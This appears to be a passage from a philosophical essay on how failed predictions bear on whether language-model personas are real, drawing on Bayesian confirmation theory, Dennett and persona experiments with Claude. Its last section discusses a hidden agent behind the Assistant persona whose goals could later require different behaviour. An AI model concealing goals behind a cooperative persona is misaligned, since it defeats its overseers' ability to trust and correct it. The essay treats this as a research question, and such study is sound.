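| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

If each test uses new auxiliaries, each failure multiplies the odds of T by another 0.64. If every test uses the same ones, we soon become convinced that T and A are not both true, but we cannot tell which is false. Together, those failures can never multiply the odds of T by less than 1 − P(A), which is 0.60 here.

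In most real series of tests, the tests share some auxiliaries and vary others. If they share only a questionnaire that has a 0.8 chance of being sound, the probability of T cannot fall below 0.32, however many tests fail. Replacing the questionnaire would remove that limit.

In Han and colleagues' correlational test, the same self-reports failed to predict behaviour in four different tasks. Anyone who doubts the questionnaire should count these results as much less than four separate failures. Contreras's questionnaire was new, so its poor results count for more, but the two questionnaires' weaknesses may not be independent, because response bias could have affected both studies.

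After the first failure, T and A are no longer independent, because if one is true, the other is probably false. It is therefore a mistake to update on a second failure by putting the new values of 0.60 and 0.20 back into the short formula. If the auxiliaries were the same, this would give T a probability of 0.55, when the correct figure is 0.58. Dorling recommends going back to the original probabilities and treating all the results as one piece of evidence.

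Dorling's example of two physics experiments with conflicting results also shows why some results deserve more weight than others. Richard Holt's apparatus did not find certain correlations that quantum theory predicted, and John Clauser's did. In his reconstruction, Dorling has the physicists initially give quantum theory a probability of 0.45. They gave Holt's apparatus a 0.8 probability of being reliable and Clauser's only 0.5. Holt's result lowered the probability of quantum theory to 0.14, and Clauser's then raised it to 0.89. Clauser's result had the larger effect because an insensitive apparatus could easily miss the correlations but would rarely produce them by chance.

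A failure to find that a persona affects behaviour is often like Holt's result, because a badly designed task can hide an effect. A positive result is safer only if a fault could not easily produce the same result. Response bias, for example, can make a model look as if it has a trait.

### Strevens's formula and the reply to it

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the Duhem-Quine problem has no solution. His alternative considers what we should believe on learning only that T and A are not both true:

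P(T | not both) = P(T) × (1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(T and A))

In the example, this is 0.70 × 0.60 / 0.72, or 0.58, the same limit that the repeated failures approached. The formula doesn't require an estimate of how well T's rivals explain the failure. T's probability falls further when the auxiliaries are more probable, so checking them still makes the failure count more against T.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this oversimplifies the problem. A failed prediction usually provides more information than the fact that T and A are not both true. The two are equivalent only if, when T and A are not both true, the failure is equally probable whether or not T is true. This holds in the original example, where the probability of failure is 0.50 in all three cases in which T, A or both are false. It does not hold if the prediction would fail 95% of the time for a model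 without an agreeable persona.

Strevens replied that he meant to isolate the part of the effect that comes from refuting the conjunction, and that evidence can also bear on T in other ways. This answers the objection to his formula as an account of the Duhem-Quine problem. But a researcher deciding what to believe about a model needs the total effect, and so must estimate what the rival hypotheses predict.

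Strevens also proposed using his approach to analyze ad hoc excuses. Gershman (2019) applies this Bayesian work to psychology, where people usually regard resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in reasoning. If someone has good reason to trust a theory and little reason to trust an auxiliary, blaming the auxiliary can be rational.

### Comparing likelihoods without priors

In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, Sober objects that many of the probabilities in the Bayesian solution have no objective meaning. He asks, for example, what the probability of Newton's theory would be if there were seven planets. If the answer is only one person's degree of belief, the calculation gives other people no reason to divide the blame the same way.

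Sober instead compares how probable each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary makes the evidence. In his medical example, a patient tests positive for tuberculosis, but we do not know which of two companies made the test kit. The chance of a positive result is:

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Patient does not | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if the Madison kit was used and by 198 to 1 if the Middleton kit was used. It is very weak evidence about which kit was used, slightly favouring Madison if the patient has the disease and favouring Middleton by 5 to 2 if not. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about the hypothesis (that the patient has tuberculosis) than about the auxiliary assumption (which kit was used), and Sober reaches this conclusion without assigning a prior probability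 to either.

This method is less helpful in the agreeableness example. If A is true, the failure favours "not T" over T by 10 to 1, and if A is false, it favours neither. The same is true with T and A exchanged. Because the likelihoods are symmetrical, the unequal blame in the Bayesian calculation came entirely from the priors of 0.70 and 0.40. Someone who rejects those priors has no reason to blame the auxiliaries more.

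Sober accepts that likelihoods sometimes cannot separate a hypothesis from an auxiliary. He also notes that a vague alternative such as "not T" often has no objective likelihood, because it covers many possibilities that predict different things. Both problems become easier to handle if the researcher names specific alternatives and makes another observation. For example, suppose a prompt either gave the model an agreeable persona or changed only its self-description. The auxiliary in doubt is that agreeable characters give way more often. The prompt did not make the model give way more often, but raters find that it made the model's ordinary replies warmer.

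Assume that warmer replies have a chance of 0.9 with an agreeable persona and 0.1 without one. The chance of no increase in giving way is 0.05 if there is an agreeable persona and such characters do give way more, and 0.95 otherwise. If the two results are independent within each combination, their joint chances are:

| | Agreeable characters give way more | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an agreeable persona | 0.045 | 0.855 |
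| The prompt changed only its self-description | 0.095 | 0.095 |

If the model has an agreeable persona, the evidence favours, by 19 to 1, the view that agreeable characters do not give way more often, but the evidence is neutral on this if the persona is not agreeable. The best-supported combination is an agreeable persona that does not give way more often. Rating the warmth of some replies would probably be more useful than a long argument about priors.

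### Testing each auxiliary by itself

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, makes a more basic objection. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), she calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem in finding degrees of belief that would justify what the scientists did. Swapping the degrees of belief assigned to the theory and the auxiliary would justify the opposite conclusion. Even Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods as a way to analyse scientific reasoning, doubts that Dorling's historical reconstruction would have impressed Lakatos.

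Mayo's example is the physicist Oliver Lodge, a spiritualist who believed that a Newtonian ether let him communicate with his dead son. In 1919, photographs of a solar eclipse showed starlight bending near the Sun by more than Newton's theory allowed. Given Lodge's degree of belief in Newton's theory, the Bayesian calculation could have made him practically certain that something other than the Sun's gravity had bent the light. No physicist, including Lodge's fellow Newtonians, accepted such confidence as evidence.

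They required a severe test instead. In Mayo's definition, a claim passes such a test if the result fits the claim and would very probably have fitted it worse if the claim were false. One proposal was that the Moon's shadow cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics showed that this would have needed a large temperature drop that nobody observed, and that the effect would have been too small anyway.

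Another excuse succeeded when one telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave a result close to Newton's prediction. Arthur Eddington and others rejected the result because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo quotes the observers' own notes, which record a serious change of focus found when they developed the plates, although Dorling thought there was no direct evidence of the distortion at the time. The photographs were usable only if the researchers knew the change in scale very precisely. They did not, so there was a good reason to reject the plates whatever one thought of Einstein.

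Mayo uses Duhem's own comparison with a doctor to argue against him. A doctor can detect strep throat with a test without estimating the probability of every other disease. Similarly, a researcher can test whether reordering the answer options changes a model's choices without deciding whether the model has a persona. In the first worked example, the probability that some auxiliary was false rose from 0.60 to 0.80, although nobody had examined any of them. By Mayo's standard, this rise does not justify concluding that the questionnaire was at fault.

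*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, a 2010 article in *Synthese*, defends Popper's approach. It holds that scientists can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses have stood up to tests, and argues that this handles Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian account does.

Mayo seems right that an auxiliary assumption needs its own test before anyone blames it for a failed prediction. But real checks are imperfect, and researchers still have to decide how much the failure should count against the trait claim when the auxiliaries have passed fairly good checks. A check that a faulty auxiliary passes 10% of the time is moderately severe, and the Bayesian calculation shows how much evidence four such checks provide together.

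### What to report when the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows that an agreeable persona has a prior probability of exactly 0.70. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought that Bayes' theorem applied only when one had an exact prior distribution. Henry Kyburg's *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* describes a simple extension that applies the theorem to every prior in a set and reports all the results. Dorling similarly treats his figures as stand-ins for qualitative judgements and trusts a conclusion only if it still holds after reasonable changes to the figures.

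For the original example, with T and A independent, the results are:

| P(A) before the failure | Multiplier for the odds of T | T if it started at 0.50 | T if it started at 0.70 | T if it started at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The multiplier is the most useful number to publish because it does not depend on the prior for T, so readers who disagree about personas can apply it to their own odds. It depends on the other guesses, though, so the researcher should vary those too. If the chance of failure without an agreeable persona is 0.95, the multiplier is 0.47 with A at 0.40 and 0.10 with A at 0.90.

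The researcher can also state the starting probability for the trait claim at which the verdict changes. With A at 0.40 and the original chances of failure, the failure makes the claim more likely false than true only for people who started below about 0.61. With A at 0.90, that threshold rises to about 0.84. If most informed readers would start between those figures, the dispute is about the auxiliaries, and another check on them will do more to resolve it than another run of the same test.

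Before the test, the researcher should add these ranges and the main rivals' predictions to the list of assumptions. Anyone who revises P(A) after seeing the result should justify the change with new evidence about the auxiliaries, since the calculation already accounts for the failure.

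## Deciding what the failure shows about whether personas are real

A failure that remains after every check can still be weak evidence against the existence of personas. In the worked example with well-checked auxiliaries, one failed prediction lowered the probability of T, the claim that a model has an agreeable persona, from 0.70 to 0.31. But T could be false because the model has a stable persona that is not agreeable, or because it has no stable persona. Suppose the probabilities of these two cases were 0.20 and 0.10 before the test. If the failure was equally likely in both cases, they rise to 0.46 and 0.23, so the probability that the model has some stable persona falls only from 0.90 to 0.77.

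### Four claims that a failure can count against

People who argue about whether a model "really has a personality" may be defending any of these claims:

1. This persona has this trait. For example, the Assistant is agreeable.
2. Human trait terms, such as "agreeable" and "conscientious", fit language models.
3. A stable persona organises the model's behaviour across contexts. This is the persona posit.
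4. Psychological description is apt at all, because beliefs, preferences and intentions help explain what the system does.

Each claim can be true even if the one before it is false. If the Assistant isn't agreeable, it may be blunt, which is also a human trait. If no human trait term fits, the model may still have a stable character that needs new terms, such as the guardedness that Contreras's raters could see in ordinary replies. If the character changes between conversations, it may still make sense to say that, within one conversation, the model wants to finish a task and remembers what the user asked for.

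Refuting the last claim, however, would also refute the other three. If preferences and beliefs explain nothing about the system, it has no persona in the relevant sense, so there is nothing that could be agreeable. A critic who rejects all four claims therefore has to argue against the last one directly, because showing that a questionnaire fails to predict sycophancy does not refute it.

### If a persona is a pattern in behaviour

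In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points. Two of his critics disagreed about whether such points are real or useful fictions. Dennett thought they deserve to count as real because they help describe real forces. He contrasted them with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of a sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

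To make this more precise, Dennett used pictures of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A pattern is real, on his view, if some description of the data is shorter than that. "Five bars, with these exceptions" is shorter if the exceptions are few enough. If each dot has a probability p of being flipped, listing the exceptions takes about

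900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

This comes to 73 bits if p is 1%, 730 if p is 25%, and 900 if p is 50%, by which point the bars have disappeared.

A persona description can pass or fail the same test. Suppose a model answers yes and no equally often, and someone who knows its persona can correctly predict 75% of its answers. The predictions save about 0.19 bits per answer. If the persona description takes 500 bits, it saves nothing overall until it has covered about 2,650 answers, so it has to work for many kinds of behaviour. It also has to beat simpler descriptions. If the model says yes 75% of the time, always predicting yes is just as accurate, and the persona description adds nothing.

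On this view, lost predictive power is evidence against the persona, because the persona is just the pattern that made prediction possible. One wrong forecast is not enough to reject the persona, since real patterns can be noisy. Dennett notes that treating a chess opponent as a rational player usually rules out only ninety percent of the legal moves. A pattern can also be real even if nobody has described it well. If someone rewrote the dots as hexadecimal digits, most people would see only a random string, but the bars would still be in the data. A failed Big Five forecast therefore counts against the pattern that the Big Five describes, but another description might still succeed.

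Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, apply Dennett's idea to the characters people talk to in chats. The philosopher Jonathan Birch considers the lasting character an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive replies. Keeling and Street respond that the character exists in the conversation, so it does not matter which computer produces the next line. A failed trait-based prediction has little bearing on this dispute, because Birch's objection would apply even if every prediction succeeded.

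For Keeling and Street, a character has a mind only if its mental states belong to the best available description of the conversation, and being shorter than the raw data isn't enough to make a description the best. They illustrate this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Callum, the other player, can predict the queen equally well by asking what the queen wants or by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has her own ideas about the queen. Thinking about Roberta also works when she steps out of character, so Callum doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind as well.

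Keeling and Street concede that some chat characters fail this test too. If a user types "You are a pirate" and the model produces pirate clichés, the instruction and the model's text prediction may explain the result just as well as a pirate psychology would. On their view, then, a failed persona forecast counts most against the persona being real when a simpler description predicts what the persona description got wrong.

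Their other contrast is with Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If a second castaway independently described Wilson's personality, we would have no reason to expect the description to match Chuck's, because the ball does nothing that could correct either of them. A chat character responds, so two users with the same wrong expectation would both learn that it was wrong. This suggests a test in which two people read the same long conversation and separately forecast what the character will do next. Their forecasts must be accurate as well as agree, since the two people might agree only because they share a stereotype.

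This kind of realism can hold even if the persona posit fails. Keeling and Street hold that a character exists only while a conversation brings it out. It can change gradually and remain the same character, but a sudden jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) may replace it with another. A model that presents a different character in every conversation could therefore have many real characters, none of which would help predict the next conversation.

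An instrumentalist uses a persona description to make predictions without claiming that the persona exists, so a failed forecast shows only that the description was a bad tool for that job. It may still be useful for something else. Marks and colleagues defend the persona selection model partly in this way, as a useful way of thinking about AI assistants. They say that they did not notice it becoming a worse predictor during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year. This is an impression, and forecasts recorded in advance would be much better evidence.

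### If a persona is a cause of behaviour

Someone who thinks that personas cause behaviour can accept more failed predictions without giving up that view. A doctor may know that a drug lowers blood pressure without being able to predict a patient's reading next Tuesday. Similarly, a persona might influence every reply even if other factors make the replies hard to predict. If changing the persona made no difference to the replies, that would be much stronger evidence against the causal view.

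Beckmann and Butlin propose three hypotheses about what produces a persona:

- Single persona vectors influence a model's behaviour in most contexts.
- Together these vectors form a space of personas with relatively few dimensions.
- This space contains distinct regions that the model tends to enter and resists leaving.

The evidence for the second hypothesis comes from Lu and colleagues' study of 275 roles. In Gemma, whose activations have thousands of dimensions, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. Reaching 70% took eight dimensions in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for distinct regions only partial.

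They use these hypotheses to ask what in a language model might count as a mind. On the instance-persona view, the mind is the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, the mind is the set of mechanisms that produces that persona in every conversation. Suppose someone becomes attached to "Aura", a persona that claims to be conscious, loses their account, and later gets the same model to behave similarly again. On the model-persona view they have found Aura again, while on the instance-persona view they have met a new individual with the same character.

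Different failures count against the two views, though an unnoticed switch of persona refutes neither. The model-persona view depends on distinct regions, so it would be in doubt if models drifted smoothly between characters without settling anywhere, or if two conversations in the same region showed incompatible values. Conflicting beliefs would matter less, because users might have told the two Auras different things. The instance-persona view requires some way to tell a new persona from a change of mood, but it doesn't require the same persona to return in another conversation.

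Beckmann and Butlin's edit of the stored activations in Qwen's Aura conversation shows why a causal realist might still think the persona is real after a failed forecast. They asked the model 12 questions about its experience, morality and safety. A language model rated the answers from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1. Someone who had mispredicted half of the answers would still have reason to think that the edited activations influenced them, though the result comes from one conversation.

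An intervention that has no effect is evidence against the supposed cause only if it could have had one. Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which steering had its greatest effect in a narrow band of middle layers and almost none in the late ones, so a researcher who changes a late layer and sees no effect has learned very little. Before counting that result against the cause, they should show that the same method, at the same layer and strength, can change some other behaviour.

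Successful interventions are not conclusive either. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal measurements are too coarse to identify mental states by themselves. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Only acceptance depends on the practical stakes, so telling the two apart requires watching behaviour as the stakes change. Similarly, an "agreeableness" direction that makes a model give way to users might represent warmth, or only a willingness to go along with them when little depends on the answer. If every prediction about agreeableness has failed but the direction still changes behaviour, the researcher has found a cause of the behaviour but may have mislabelled it.

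### Traits that explain differences between models

Psychologists often treat a trait as a latent variable, something unobserved that explains why people's answers and behaviours vary together. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that this practice makes sense only if the variable is real and causes the scores. A model that fits the data is evidence for such a cause but not proof, because many other processes could produce the same data. They add that the standard models explain differences between people but do not establish that the trait does anything inside one person.

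The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Replying in *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) accepts that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. Most of Han and colleagues' correlations compared runs of a single language model, so on the 2003 view, the failure of those correlations would not refute a trait that explains differences between language models.

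Language models also allow a test that psychologists can't run on people. Suppose people with John's level of intelligence answer a certain question correctly 70% of the time. John might have a 70% chance on every attempt, or 70% of such people might always be right and the rest always wrong. Borsboom and colleagues explain that to find out, you would have to brainwash John between attempts so that he forgot the question. Starting a new conversation does this for a language model. If ten equally agreeable models give way on a dilemma 70% of the time overall, a researcher can check whether each does so about 70% of the time or seven always do and three never do. In the second case, the trait score describes the group correctly but doesn't reliably predict what any one model will do.

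The main evidence against a latent trait is that behaviours fail to vary together as they should. If one trait is the only thing that links behaviours i and j, their correlation should be

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

where λ is each behaviour's loading on the trait. With four behaviours, it follows that

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

because each product multiplies the same four loadings.

Suppose that caution makes models refuse ambiguous requests, add disclaimers, ask before deleting files and choose safe bets, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. All three products should then be 0.168. Now suppose that refusals correlate with disclaimers at 0.56, and asking first correlates with safe bets at 0.30, but neither of the first two behaviours correlates with either of the last two. One product is still 0.168, but the other two are zero. Two separate tendencies would explain this better than a single trait of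 caution. With only 25 models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the test would detect only large differences between the products.

### Which failures are strong evidence

| Failure | Strength as evidence against personas | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire was biased | Weak | The researchers did not measure the trait, so its absence from the behaviour proves little |
| The trait had the wrong label | Weak | A warm character with firm opinions is still a character, and a better label may predict its behaviour |
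| The persona switched unnoticed | Weak, unless switches are frequent and unpredictable | The forecast described one persona and the test measured another |
| Behaviours that should go together do not, after checks on the auxiliaries | Strong against the persona posit | A persona that organises behaviour should make those behaviours vary together |
| Changing the supposed internal cause leaves behaviour unchanged | Strong against that cause | The behaviour does not depend on it, provided that the same method works elsewhere |
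| A non-persona explanation predicts new cases better | Strong against the persona posit, and sometimes against psychological description | The persona adds nothing to the forecast |

A failure caused by a lack of ability is weak evidence about whether personas are real. The near-zero correlation in sycophancy between sessions is also weak evidence, because it was calculated between behaviour after a questionnaire and behaviour without one.

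The strong failures affect some positions more than others. Finding that an internal direction has no effect is a serious problem for someone who identified the persona with that direction, but Dennett could accept the result as long as the persona still predicted behaviour. If a simple rule such as "this model usually picks option B" predicts the model's choices between gambles better than its supposed caution does, then caution is no longer a real pattern on Dennett's view. A causal realist could still say that caution has a small effect, but would need an intervention to prove it.

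The better explanation must also predict cases that nobody used to construct it. Anyone who has seen a model's answers to 52 dilemmas can write a separate rule for each, and those rules will fit the answers better than any persona, but they won't predict the answer to a new dilemma. The range of cases an explanation covers matters too. If a response bias explains a model's gambles but not its refusals, it casts doubt on the persona only as an explanation of the gambles.

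### The coin that favoured Claude's preferences

Marks and colleagues report an experiment that is a good test of the table. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user proposes a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Claude should work out the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of its favourite tasks. If it lands tails, Claude should write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue it.

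Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then combined five preferred tasks with five dispreferred ones and swapped which task went with heads, giving 50 versions. A model that was merely biased towards the word "heads" would favour the preferred task in only half of them. Claude systematically favoured the preferred outcome, while the pre-trained model it came from typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

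The failed prediction was that a network which only predicts plausible text would write the user as reporting a fair toss. The researchers took the preferences from Anthropic's separate tests of which tasks Claude chooses and used no questionnaire. An unnoticed switch is possible in one sense, because the Assistant may have influenced the user's lines.

None of the strong failures applies. Claude's preferences in one setting matched its behaviour in another, and the researchers did not try changing an internal cause. The persona also predicted the result better than the obvious non-persona explanation, a fair coin. If we consider only heads and tails, recording the result in the published example takes about 0.09 bits with a forecast based on Claude's preferences and 1 bit with a 50% forecast. The result therefore supports the claim that the Assistant has preferences. It counts against the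 auxiliary assumption that a persona affects only its own lines, and against the idea that a post-trained model merely predicts text.

In the published example, the dispreferred task is also dangerous, so the bias might arise because post-training taught the network to avoid anything that leads towards harmful text, whatever the Assistant prefers. A better comparison would use two harmless tasks, one of which Claude strongly prefers. If the bias disappears, harm avoidance is the better explanation.

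### Agents, routers, stories and leaks

Marks and colleagues suggest several ways something besides the Assistant could be influencing the text. The most dramatic is an agent behind the persona. By an agent, they mean something that has preferences about future states, reasons about consequences and acts to bring about the states it prefers. Internet memes depict this agent as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. On this reading, the network itself has preferences that mirror the Assistant's, and it acts on them even when writing the user's words.

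Keeling and Street reject the shoggoth partly because, outside a dialogue, a post-trained model shows little sign of having a psychology. In one example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting and continued it with the technical metadata of a programming notebook. But the coin result is an exception, and Keeling and Street need to explain it.

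A router, like the one that might switch between Alice and Bob, is a simpler but less likely explanation of the coin example. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, for instance, it could learn to change personas until it found one the user liked. Marks and colleagues do not apply this idea to the coin, but a router might similarly select a version of the user who reports the convenient result. However, they expect such a mechanism to be crude and to work badly far from its training, and writing the user's turn is very different from what Claude practised in post-training.

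The third reading is leakage, in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the network writes, including other characters' lines. This fits well with another of their observations, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it was given the opening of a plain document on how to make anthrax, even though the document contained no Assistant. Leakage explains the coin less directly, because a user who shared the Assistant's tastes still could not decide how a coin lands, only lie about it. Leakage would have to make the network favour any words that lead to something the Assistant likes, whoever is speaking.

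Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way. This easily explains the coin result, because an author decides how coins land in a story.

They do not report experiments that separate these readings, but the readings make different predictions:

| Test | Agent | Router | Leakage | Favourable story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
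| The toss decides a human character's task, with no Assistant present | Bias, if the agent cares what happens in any text | Little or no bias | Bias | No bias |
| One result brings a dull task now but spares the Assistant a much worse one later | Favours the dull task | Favours the pleasant task | Favours the pleasant task | Favours the dull task |
| Steer the activations away from the Assistant just before the result | Bias remains | Bias probably remains | Bias shrinks | Bias probably remains |
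| Put the toss in an unfamiliar format | Bias remains | Bias disappears | Bias remains | Bias remains |

These predictions are rough because the readings behind them are rough. For example, a sophisticated leak might include the Assistant's ability to plan, and would then favour the dull task. The pattern across several tests is therefore more informative than any single result. The researchers should also repeat each test on the pre-trained model, in case the new wording makes one result more natural.

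While Qwen read a user's messages, its position on the Assistant Axis hardly depended on which persona was answering. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model was using the axis to represent the user. This also bears on leakage because, if Claude works the same way, the Assistant may not have been active during the user's turn. But Claude was writing a user message, not reading one as Qwen was. The best check would be to measure Claude's activations at the word just before "heads".

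Which reading is right affects what a trait-based prediction can achieve. If the Assistant's traits leak, a correct description of the Assistant predicts more of the text than people expected. If the network writes a story, a description that is correct today can still produce a wrong forecast, because the plot requires a helpful assistant to become corrupt. If a router selects the persona, as in the case of Alice and Bob, the forecast must also cover how that selection works.

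The most serious case would be an agent behind the persona. The Assistant could have every trait people ascribe to it, and predictions based on those traits could succeed for years, until the agent's goals required different behaviour. Marks and colleagues note that such agency is possible in principle, since networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go learned to pursue goals without any personas. They think that training a language model is more likely to reuse its existing personas, because that is an easier way to produce the behaviour developers reward. They are less sure that this will remain true as post-training grows.
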